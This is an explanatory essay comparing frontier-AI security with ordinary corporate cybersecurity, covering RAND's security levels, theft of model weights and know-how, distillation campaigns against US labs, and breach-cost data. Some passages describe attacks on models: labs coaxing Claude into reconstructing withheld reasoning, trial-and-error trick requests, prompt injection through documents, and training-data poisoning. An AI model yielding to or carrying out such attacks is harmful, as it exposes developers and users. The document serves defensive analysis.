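# Frontier-AI security and ordinary cybersecurity: a difference of kind or of degree

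## The security chief's procedure and the two answers

Frontier-AI security is the work of protecting the most capable AI models, and the companies that train them, from theft, tampering and sabotage. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers because they train models at or near the highest capability of their time. People in the field disagree about what kind of job the developers' security staff have. Some think it is the same job a security chief has at any large company, but with a more valuable asset to protect. Others think the security chief's usual method fails because of the asset's value, the governments that want it and the harm its theft could do to outsiders. The disagreement matters in practice because an auditor who holds the first view will ask whether the company did the usual things well, while one who holds the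 second will ask whether those things can work at all.

### What there is to steal

A large language model is mostly a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model performs well, and the finished weights hold what the model can do. Frontier models already took up terabytes when the US research organisation RAND (2024) published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study that supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate. RAND singled out the weights because a thief who takes them gets the product of the developer's computing time, data and years of research without having to repeat any of it. Estimates that RAND collected put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a stolen copy would cost far less. The thief would need computers to run it, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a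 token is a word or part of one). The thief would also need the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of the network that the weights fill, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

Theft also ends the developer's control. Ordinary customers reach a model through the developer's servers, where the developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has said that when a developer publishes a model's weights openly, users can run the model on their own computers without sharing data with the developer, and misuse becomes harder to monitor. A thief is in the same position as those users. In *Security*, a talk she gave as co-lead of an industry task force on the subject, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that the thief can then remove any safety training the developer added before release.

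No one can take back a leaked copy of a model. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The count is based on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

### The procedure in an ordinary company

Preventing this is the job of the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security. Banks, hospitals and factories have CISOs too, and most of them use some version of enterprise risk management, in which they list assets and threats, estimate losses, choose safeguards and accept the remaining risk. As an example, imagine an invented company that makes industrial pumps, employs 2,000 people, and runs one factory and a web shop.

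Its CISO starts by deciding what to protect. The design drawings matter because they took years to make and a competitor would want them. The customer records and the computers that run the factory floor also matter, but the canteen menu doesn't need protection.

Next she estimates the loss. Suppose a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money for the key, would stop the factory for two weeks and cost $4 million. Based on figures from insurers and similar firms, she puts the chance at about 5 per cent a year, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. She does the same calculation for the other assets, but in some cases the data are much worse because, for example, nobody knows what the drawings are worth to a competitor.

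Then she lists who might attack: ransomware gangs, a rival, an employee who leaves angry. She may include foreign intelligence services near the bottom.

Now she can choose controls, which are individual safeguards such as an encrypted disk or a rule that two people must approve a payment. She can pick them from existing catalogues. The US government's catalogue, SP 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a general list of security and privacy controls that sector standards draw on. She finds that offline backups and quicker software updates would together cost $60,000 a year and cut the chance of the ransomware attack from 5 per cent to 2. That lowers the expected loss by $120,000, so she buys them. Round-the-clock monitoring would bring the chance down to 1 per cent, but she decides against it because it would cost another $150,000 and save only $40,000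 more.

After that she checks that the controls work. Outside testers try to break in, and an auditor compares what the company does with its written policies. Lately she also manages AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and need accounts and permissions inside the network. Finally, the board sets her budget, and a director signs to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Here that is a 2 per cent chance each year of losing $4 million, or an expected loss of $80,000 a year. If the director has misjudged the risk, the company's owners bear most of the cost.

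### RAND's two scales

The pump company can describe its attackers loosely, but RAND wanted a vocabulary that developers and governments could share. It interviewed 32 experts, eight of them senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five grades of attacker, called operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), and five grades of defence, called security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system reaches a given security level when it can stop the attacker with the same number. The table condenses the definitions, which a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces in full.

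| Grade | Attacker (OC) | Upper size of one operation | Defence of the same number (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with sensitive access | Likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
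| 4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, with state resources | Likely stops most such operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The budgets increase tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND writes that a system at each of the first four security levels "can likely thwart" the attacker, but for SL5 it writes only that someone could plausibly make that claim. By RAND's definition, the leading cyber nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

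RAND put insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates with a million dollars to spend because stopping either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. Unlike the syndicates, a disgruntled researcher has little money and perhaps little hacking skill, but he already has a login.

RAND writes that the grades in the five rows mark thresholds along a continuum, not wholly distinct groups of attackers, and warns against reading a difference of kind into them. Each level matches a set of security measures with the attacker those measures would probably stop. The levels do not determine how much security a company needs, because somebody still has to decide which attacker to worry about.

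### The case that this is a standard job

*Securing AI: Similar or Different?*, a 2023 paper by Chuvakin, Stone and Popova-Jones of Google Cloud's Office of the CISO, is an early statement of the standard view. Intended for CISOs and their teams, it covers the usual areas of a security programme, from governance and network security to threat detection and testing, and explains how AI resembles and differs from older software in each.

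Most of the pump company's procedure is in the shared column. Both kinds of system need access control, encryption and backups, both attract data thieves, and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) applies to both. The listed differences are mostly new threats. Attackers can feed a model inputs that trick it into errors, corrupt the data it learns from, or extract training data it has memorised. Chuvakin and his co-authors advise adding these to the threat model and training testers who know about them, which amounts to running the old process with a longer list of threats. They do acknowledge that the potential for harm may be "exponentially higher" with AI, but they offer no estimate.

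The paper supports the claim that AI in general fits the CISO's procedure, but it does not discuss the harder case of an intelligence service that wants to copy a frontier model's weights. It covers the development, deployment and use of AI by "business and other organizations", and excludes the use of AI by attackers. It does mention that a company should protect proprietary models from unauthorised access.

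For that case, the standard view has three further arguments. The first is that weights are intellectual property, which companies guard without being told to. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) present this as an argument for governments to stay away, in order to answer it. The argument is that market and reputational incentives already push developers to protect their models, that several have published security commitments, and that many have the money and expertise to carry them out.

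The existing catalogues also seem to apply. Among the standards that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft cite in their security frameworks, Mitch and colleagues found SP 800-53 and others that companies outside AI use, such as SOC 2, an accountants' scheme for auditing service providers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, advises operators to start with NIST's control set for high-impact systems and note where AI hardware needs more. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) adapts the risk-management steps to AI. It helps organisations fit proportional, layered safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life and keep them in line with established standards.

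State hackers are not new either. Defence contractors have had to guard classified information against foreign governments for decades, under rules that Mitch and colleagues count among the precedents for AI. Google itself lost trade secrets in Operation Aurora, a campaign from China that came to light in 2010. According to RAND, it began with targeted phishing, a common technique. RAND concedes that most security experts will probably find the majority of its 38 attack methods familiar. Many of its interviewees also understood that plenty of organisations, not only frontier developers, already have many of the recommended safeguards in place, especially at the lower levels.

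### The case that the usual method fails

RAND reads the same history differently. It lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies as organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It also cites the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment, according to which multiple foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. RAND infers that the rules and resources of those sectors do not reliably keep foreign states out. If so, an AI developer can take little comfort in the fact that other companies face state hackers too.

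In 2024, RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called SL5 unachievable at that time and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community and some equipment that did not yet exist.

RAND's other objection concerns whose losses the procedure counts. Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their models, and RAND adds public security as a second. When an organisation is responsible for more than its own finances, one security team's idiosyncratic judgement can hurt people who have no connection with the company. General frameworks such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework have moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND considers this reasonable for organisations responsible mainly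 for their own economic well-being, such as the pump company, but a problem where many other people depend on the outcome.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, puts this in economic terms. He writes that companies currently experience "only a fraction of the potential harm" when someone compromises their systems. For example, a foreign power could plant hidden access in an AI system for use in a future war, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. He argues that competition makes the problem worse because a developer that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not.

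Mitch and colleagues share the worry about competition but are less sure about the harm. Regulators can judge from the record of nuclear and electric power what a lapse may do to the public. AI has little precedent, so Mitch and colleagues think the right policy depends on how dangerous decision-makers believe the models are. Those who expect catastrophe will want strict government standards, while those with a more measured view may settle for industry schemes or voluntary partnerships.

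### Standard up to a point

A third group accepts both arguments and tries to find where one stops applying and the other starts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide the clearest version, though they study a different asset, algorithmic insights. These are the techniques and design knowledge that make a model better, and they sit in code, documents and people's heads as well as on servers. They find that protection at levels 1 and 2 matches industry good practice and hardly burdens daily work. Level 3 is more demanding, with formal classification of data and a programme against insider threats, but still seems achievable "within recognizable corporate structures". Levels 4 and 5 would probably reshape how a company operates, including its travel rules and buildings, and some of the measures may be impossible without government help.

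If that carries over to weights, which are easier to lock up in one place, ordinary cybersecurity ends at about SL3. Frontier companies are also roughly at that level now, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on AI companies' defences. Thiergart puts the limit one level higher. She says that SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires industry and government to work together. She adds that the government's existing methods will not simply transfer, because security clearances take too long for AI companies and a high share of their technical staff are not US citizens. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a standard for that top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, arguing that frontier development needs data-centre rules specific to its use.

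The experts RAND interviewed did not agree on where the boundary lies. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, and at SL3 they disagreed over details. Above that the disagreement became conceptual. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker, including states, which is about the strongest form of the standard view. At the other, some thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, the middle view is wrong too, because going beyond ordinary security would add expense without seriously hindering such an attack. RAND does not say how many experts took either position. It thanks several security chiefs by name, including Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Phil Venables, then of Google Cloud, and adds that not everyone it consulted supports all its conclusions.

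The middle view may have less independent support than it appears to. Nevo led the 2024 study, co-wrote the 2026 one and wrote the essay, and Thiergart's task force works with RAND's levels. The 2026 study did run its own expert workshop, but people who start from the same five levels will tend to look for the break between two of them.

### A test for a difference in kind

Both camps can accept every fact above and still disagree, because "different in kind" has no fixed meaning. A usable test is to examine each step of the procedure separately. A step differs in kind if the usual method would give the wrong answer, or no answer, even when carried out competently and with full funding.

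The two conditions exclude a lot of bad evidence. Companies are often breached through neglect. RAND recounts that the breach of the password manager LastPass started from a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. A better-run programme would have installed the fix, so the case is evidence of poor execution rather than a flaw in the method. Similarly, even if a frontier developer needs fifty times the pump company's budget, the difference is one of degree as long as the usual method, given that budget, picks the right safeguards.

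Suppose instead that the pump company kept a tank of chlorine next to a town. However carefully its CISO estimated what sabotage of the tank would cost the company in repairs, lawsuits and lost orders, the harm to the town might be far greater. More staff or better software would not fix this, because her estimate leaves out the town. Her procedure would give a wrong answer in the sense of the test, even though no AI is involved. Governments dealt with this problem long ago in the chemical and nuclear industries by taking part of the decision away from the company. A difference in kind from ordinary corporate security therefore need not be unprecedented.

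Whether the security chief's calculation is wrong depends on whom she owes a duty to. If she owes it only to the company, her calculation is correct. The test also counts losses to outsiders, and a reader who thinks those losses shouldn't count will find fewer differences in kind.

Others may draw the line elsewhere. If a job differs in kind as soon as it needs new controls, then even a bank with a customer-service chatbot has a different kind of job, since the tricks that Chuvakin and colleagues list require tests that its security engineers may never have run. The line could also fall where a company can no longer manage without the state, which on Thiergart's account is SL5. Or one could follow RAND's continuum and say that there is no line, only attackers with more people, time and money.

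## Deciding what to protect: weights, know-how and outputs

The pump company's CISO started by listing what an attacker might want. Her counterpart at a frontier developer would list customer records and payroll too, but three other assets matter more: the model's weights, the company's know-how (the techniques that let it train a better model than its rivals can), and the model's outputs, which it sells to almost anyone who opens an account. Most of the debate about frontier-AI security concerns the weights, which leaves open whether a company that guarded them perfectly would still have much to lose.

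### Why the weights come first

RAND puts the weights first because they combine the developer's computing power, data and methods in one file. A thief who takes only the data or only the methods still needs the rest. RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work and warns that anyone who stole them would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

The thief still needs hardware, and for a frontier model that usually means a data centre. NTIA notes that large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether takedown requests and other legal tools can limit the spread of copies. A hobbyist who downloads leaked weights might therefore be unable to run them, but a foreign government or a large technology company already has the machines.

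Weights are also fairly easy to find and isolate, because they are files in known places. RAND's benchmark requires keeping them on servers and off laptops from its second security level upward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this rule removes whole categories of attack on employees' devices. They found no equivalent rule for know-how.

### Know-how that people carry in their heads

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights by when they apply. Some apply before and during training, such as a new network design or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its tasks. Their definition of algorithmic insights excludes the weights, the raw data and general knowledge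 that is already public.

These insights are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of methods could match a result with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, but it is a single model and becomes outdated, while a stolen method improves every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that if a rival had obtained RLHF before its inventors published it, the rival would have had no new model to run but could have improved every language model it went on to build. It would still have needed chips, data and engineers. A thief without those can do little with a stolen method except sell it to someone who has them.

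To find out how such things leak, the RAND team extended its earlier catalogue of attacks on weights. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten of them in San Francisco and ten remotely, and rated how feasible each attack would be for each of the five grades of attacker. The finished catalogue has 44 attack methods in nine categories, which run from stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to spying and armed break-ins. Six methods are new, and most of them need no hacking:

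- recruiting or exploiting former employees
- drawing an employee out in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- corrupting training data so that a model later leaks insights

The participants worried most about human intelligence (spies and informants) and about employees who accidentally reveal information at a conference or a party. They also rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

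The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Each of its five levels adds measures to the matching level for weights. At level 2, teams informally limit sensitive research to those who need it. Level 3 has named compartments, each with its own list of authorised people and confidentiality agreement. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy hired into one can't read the files of another. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

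Even the top security level can't protect an idea as well as a locked server protects a file. Someone stealing weights has to move terabytes of data, which a company can slow down by limiting outgoing traffic. But workshop participants thought that the central mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Researchers who change jobs also take what they remember with them. Dividing know-how into compartments hinders the work, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

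A company may reasonably put less effort into protecting its insights than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. They take no position on which insights deserve protection, since some might do more good if shared. But they think that anyone who wants to protect insights must also protect the weights, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

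Some of their experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that acoustic damping and rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, two of the more expensive measures, were necessary or worth the money. Most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against foreign states.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of what a model does without accessing the developer's files. In distillation, an engineer sends many tasks to a strong model (the teacher), saves its answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to answer in the same way. The most useful answers include the chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it replies, because the student can then learn the method as well as the result.

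Distillation is an ordinary technique. In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash. Academics also distil commercial models in their research, and the field largely accepts this. American developers object to competitors who do it in secret, on a huge scale and against the terms of use.

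In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a warning that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Many of the requests went through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide customers' locations, and through premium accounts shared among teams of developers.

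Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early that year. They may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but the list can't be right for the original R1. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. But the figure was never a full account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek had said it excluded earlier research and experiments.

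The best numbers come from Anthropic, one of the victims. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts of exchanges (a request and its answer) for five Chinese companies. The daily averages below are those counts divided by the number of days, taking "between May and July" to mean all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
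| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Lawfare reported that by February, Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts for all the Chinese labs it had caught. Alibaba's total for three months is more than nine times that. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The counts also mix different uses. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning it had already harvested.

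The two accounts overlap but do not fully match. Anthropic accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not on the agencies' list of six, but not StepFun, which is. The agencies write that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic says the campaigns it has traced since February targeted its Opus models, though it also reports that Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Fable and gave up.

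In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation but said the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of the American originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). Anthropic is more worried. Its own research found that distillation greatly improves a model's coding, reasoning and agentic work, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges hardly mention them, and it warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in strict measures against these competitors, so it would help if independent researchers repeated the work.

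China rejects the April accusation, which its embassy called "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The practice is not limited to Chinese companies. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

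Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, because the teacher model stays on the developer's servers throughout. The developer could stop distillation completely by closing its service, but then it would have no business, so it has to work out which customers are doing it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs the agencies want developers to look for, such as accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once. Developers can then give suspects subtly altered answers or quietly switch them to a weaker model, though this cheats any paying customer who is wrongly suspected.

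Anthropic also tries to make the answers less useful for training by having Claude return a reference to its reasoning instead of the raw text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

### Chip designs and other trade secrets

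None of these three problems is peculiar to AI, since a chip designer has them all. The layout of a new processor is a file that took years of work and a lot of computing to produce, and it is as easy to copy as a file of weights. Much of the knowledge of how to manufacture chips is in the heads of engineers who may later work for a competitor. And anyone can buy the finished chip and take it apart, which US trade-secret law generally allows if the buyer obtained it honestly.

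These thefts differ in what the thief has to do next. Someone who steals a design for an advanced chip needs a factory that can make it, and only a handful of companies have one. The pump company's rival needs at least a foundry and some machine tools. Someone who steals weights needs computers, which cloud companies rent out by the hour. A stolen chip design also gives no advantage until the chips are made months later, whereas a thief with computers ready could be running a stolen model within days.

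Outputs differ more from what ordinary companies protect than weights or know-how do. A rival who takes a pump apart learns how that pump works but still has to design the next one. With a model, the rival can train a competitor directly on its answers, and the developer produces millions of them a day. There is still some precedent, since companies that sell maps, price data or legal databases have long fought customers who copy the product a page at a time.

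The ordinary method works up to this point, so we have not yet found a difference in kind. A competent CISO with enough money would list all three assets and see that they need different safeguards. She might find the know-how and the outputs impossible to protect fully, but chip designers and map publishers face the same problem. The method becomes hard to apply when she has to value each asset.

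### How long stolen weights stay valuable

A frontier model stays at the frontier only briefly. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Mahmood (2026) cites the estimate in testimony to a US House committee on China. The estimate only approximates the lag for open models, meaning those whose weights anyone may download, but some of the best-known Chinese models, including DeepSeek's R1, are open. If an open model of similar ability will appear within the year, a thief who steals a closed one has an advantage only until then.

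The value can fall fast. Suppose that a new model gives its developer an advantage worth $1 billion a month at release, that this advantage falls evenly to zero over four months as rivals catch up, and that a theft wipes out whatever is left.

A theft on release day costs $2 billion, because the remaining advantage averages $0.5 billion a month for four months. Two months later, the advantage has fallen to $0.5 billion a month and averages $0.25 billion a month over the two months it has left, so a theft then costs $0.5 billion. Three-quarters of the value is gone halfway through the four months. In general, if the advantage starts at *v* a month and lasts *T* months, a theft after *t* months costs *v*(*T* − *t*)²/2*T*. With a seven-month lag, a theft would cost $3.5 billion on release day and about $1.8 billion two months later.

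This decline is a poor reason to skimp on safeguards that take years to build if the developer keeps releasing equally valuable models. With a release every four months, the figure returns to $2 billion each time, and a theft on a random day costs $0.67 billion on average. A CISO considering a two-year building project should estimate the value of the models that will be on the servers when it is finished.

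The length of the lag also depends on how well the other assets are protected. If the agencies are right about how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, an American company that stopped it would probably see the lag grow, and its weights would become more worth stealing. Weights may seem less valuable in this argument partly because competitors can already learn so much from the outputs.

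*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives another reason to value weights less. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each task, which is called inference scaling. By Ord's rule of thumb, a hundredfold increase in computing per task is worth about as much as a 25-fold increase in training compute. This improvement adds nothing to the weights, so a thief gets only the benefit of the training and has to pay for the longer computation on every task. In Ord's example, if training stayed at about the level of GPT-4 while computing per task grew a hundredfold, stealing the weights would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, which he estimates falls by about three-quarters each year.

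How much this matters depends on how heavily the thief wants to use the model. At RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens, a task that takes a million tokens costs $5. A rival company running a million such tasks a day would pay $5 million a day, and in 16 days would spend more than the estimated $78 million it cost to train GPT-4. An intelligence service that needed only a thousand tasks would pay $5,000. Ord likewise limits the point to thieves who use the model at anything like the scale of today's leading services.

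Ord's premise may not hold either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, which does not look like a plateau. Ord also considers the possibility that developers will use the extra computing power in training, by having a slow, careful model produce the material the next one learns from. The benefit would then end up in the weights, where a thief could take it.

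Both arguments are about advantage over competitors. The harm a stolen model could do depends on its capabilities, which don't change when a better model comes out. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon on release day, it can still do so three years later. It may become more dangerous with age, because computers get cheaper and, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, small teams can add a lot to an existing model with inexpensive techniques. High running costs offer little protection, since a successful attack may require running the model on only a few tasks.

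Two things could reduce the harm from the theft. Defenders might prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that the model is good at finding. Or someone might publish an equally dangerous open model, in which case the theft would add little to the danger, though the danger would remain. A CISO cannot use a sales forecast to predict when either will happen.

Weights need two values in the inventory, one for the developer's commercial loss and one for the harm to others. The second value is also a reason to spend more on protecting them. The difference between the two is clearest for old models. A CISO who follows the usual practice of relaxing protection as an asset loses market value might leave last year's weights in a poorly guarded archive. That would make commercial sense, but it would be a serious mistake, due as much to the method as to the CISO, if the model was dangerous and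 nothing comparable was freely available.

### Weaknesses that an inventory of thefts leaves out

Some specialists in attacks on machine learning object to the emphasis on preventing theft. They argue that it protects a few companies from spies while the technology itself remains insecure in the many places that use it. An engineer can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software that exposes medical records, but if a user can prompt a model to reveal records from its training data, there may be no line of code to patch. The developer might have to retrain the model, change its instructions or accept the risk. A better-guarded data centre also wouldn't stop hidden commands in a document from taking over a model that processes it, or fix the corrupted training data that Chuvakin and colleagues warn about.

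The objection to the RAND studies is fair, at least if they are read as inventories. Security staff traditionally protect confidentiality (nobody unauthorised can read the data), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (it is there when needed). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal with confidentiality and discuss the other two only where they affect it. A CISO who treated their list as complete would leave out attacks that alter the weights without stealing them.

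But the two subjects are harder to separate than the objection suggests. The labs that got Claude to reveal its reasoning exploited this kind of weakness to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of a similar problem inside the company. Even without an attack, a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show an employee material from a compartment she isn't allowed to enter.

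## Estimating the loss from breach data

The pump company's CISO estimated the cost of a ransomware attack using figures from insurers and similar firms. Security staff at a frontier developer can look up the same kind of figures. Researchers have interviewed hundreds of breached organisations, pooled tens of thousands of insurance claims and catalogued more than 150,000 public incidents. Few of those incidents resemble the theft of a model's weights, so the figures help only to the extent that findings about ordinary breaches also apply to weight theft.

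### What the breach studies measure

The most quoted figure is IBM's (2026) average of $4.99 million per breach, from an annual report that relies on interviews by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Insurance claims give a much lower number, with half of the paid claims in Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) costing less than $83,000. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses public records such as company filings and lawsuits. The oldest of the four studies, by Sasha Romanosky of RAND, found a typical cost of about $200,000, as reported in RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016).

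| Source | Sample | Typical loss | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | About 600 breached organisations, 2025–26 | Mean $4.99 million | No figure |
| Verizon | US insurance claims, 2019–2025 | Median $83,000 | 10% above $920,000; 2.5% above $5 million |
| Cyentia Institute | Public incidents with reported losses, 2015–2024 | Median $603,000; mean $14 million | 5% above $32 million |
| RAND (Romanosky) | 12,000 incidents from a private database | About $200,000 | No figure |

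IBM's figure is 60 times Verizon's, partly because IBM reports a mean and Verizon reports a median. A few huge losses can pull up a mean, but they have little effect on a median, which is the middle value. Verizon's mean would also run to seven figures, but its researchers left it out so that language models would not spread it.

The samples also differ, because IBM's contains only organisations that had a breach and were willing to talk about it. According to databreachcost.pages.dev (2026), an anonymous reference site, the costs are the interviewees' own estimates, and IBM's 2025 average left out breaches of more than a million records. If the 2026 average does too, it doesn't reflect the cost of the worst breaches.

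Insurance claims are firmer evidence in one respect, because an insurer had to pay the money or set it aside. But Verizon's data leave out reputational damage and anything the policy did not cover, and when a loss exceeded the policy's limit, they record only the limit. They also omit claims on which the insurer paid nothing, most of which were presumably small. The reported median is therefore probably higher than the median for all claims, and the largest losses are understated.

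Cyentia's public records omit undisclosed incidents and mostly cover direct losses, such as response costs and lost revenue. They come from a database formerly run by Advisen, the company that supplied Romanosky's data. The two studies probably share many incidents, so their agreement about typical losses is weaker evidence than it seems. Cyentia's median loss has also risen fast, reaching $2.9 million in 2024.

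Romanosky found that most incidents cost a company less than 0.4 per cent of its annual revenue, and he compared this with the 5 per cent that businesses may lose to fraud. He concluded that companies have no strong incentive to spend more on security and may already be spending the right amount. This supports the standard view of the CISO's job, as long as only the company's own costs matter.

Share prices could in principle reflect the losses these studies miss, since investors care about reputation and future sales. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, found that when attackers took personal financial information, shareholders lost much more than the attack's out-of-pocket costs. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* puts the direct cost of the breach at the retailer Target,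 for example, at $292 million, but Target's earnings before interest and taxes fell by $1.58 billion in a year.

In *Discerning Cyber Risk*, Clare and Coggeshall (2026) followed 176 incidents at listed American companies and found that the victims' shares trailed the market by almost 5 per cent after a year. They compared each company with the average of all companies in the index, without adjusting for its size or debts, and gave no margin of error. The gap shrank from 2.6 to 1.6 per cent between the 101st and 151st trading days before growing again, which suggests that the estimate is very noisy. Clare and Coggeshall work for a group that sells a cyber risk score. Other researchers have found no significant effect on average.

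### A few breaches account for most of the money

Suppose 1,000 companies suffer a breach, and 990 of them lose $1 million each while the other ten lose $1 billion each. The median loss is $1 million, but the total is $10.99 billion, so the mean is about $11 million. A researcher who happened to survey only the 990 would estimate the mean at $1 million, about one-eleventh of the true figure. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, because rare, very large values account for much of the total.

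A heavy tail makes even a random sample unreliable. If one breach in a hundred costs $1 billion and the rest cost $1 million each, a sample of 100 breaches has a 37 per cent chance of containing no billion-dollar breach. The researcher would then report a mean of $1 million. The mean would be $11 million with one such breach in the sample and $21 million with two. If only one breach in a thousand costs $1 billion, a sample as large as IBM's has a 55 per cent chance of missing them all.

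Real losses are similarly skewed by large incidents. In the Cyentia Institute's data, the mean loss is 23 times the median. The 100 largest incidents in its *Information Risk Insights Study, Xtreme Edition* cost $18 billion over five years, an average of $180 million each. At the insurer AXA XL, claims above $1 million made up 88 per cent of all cyber losses over a decade, according to FF News' *Large Loss Claims Account for 88% of All Its Global Cyber Losses*.

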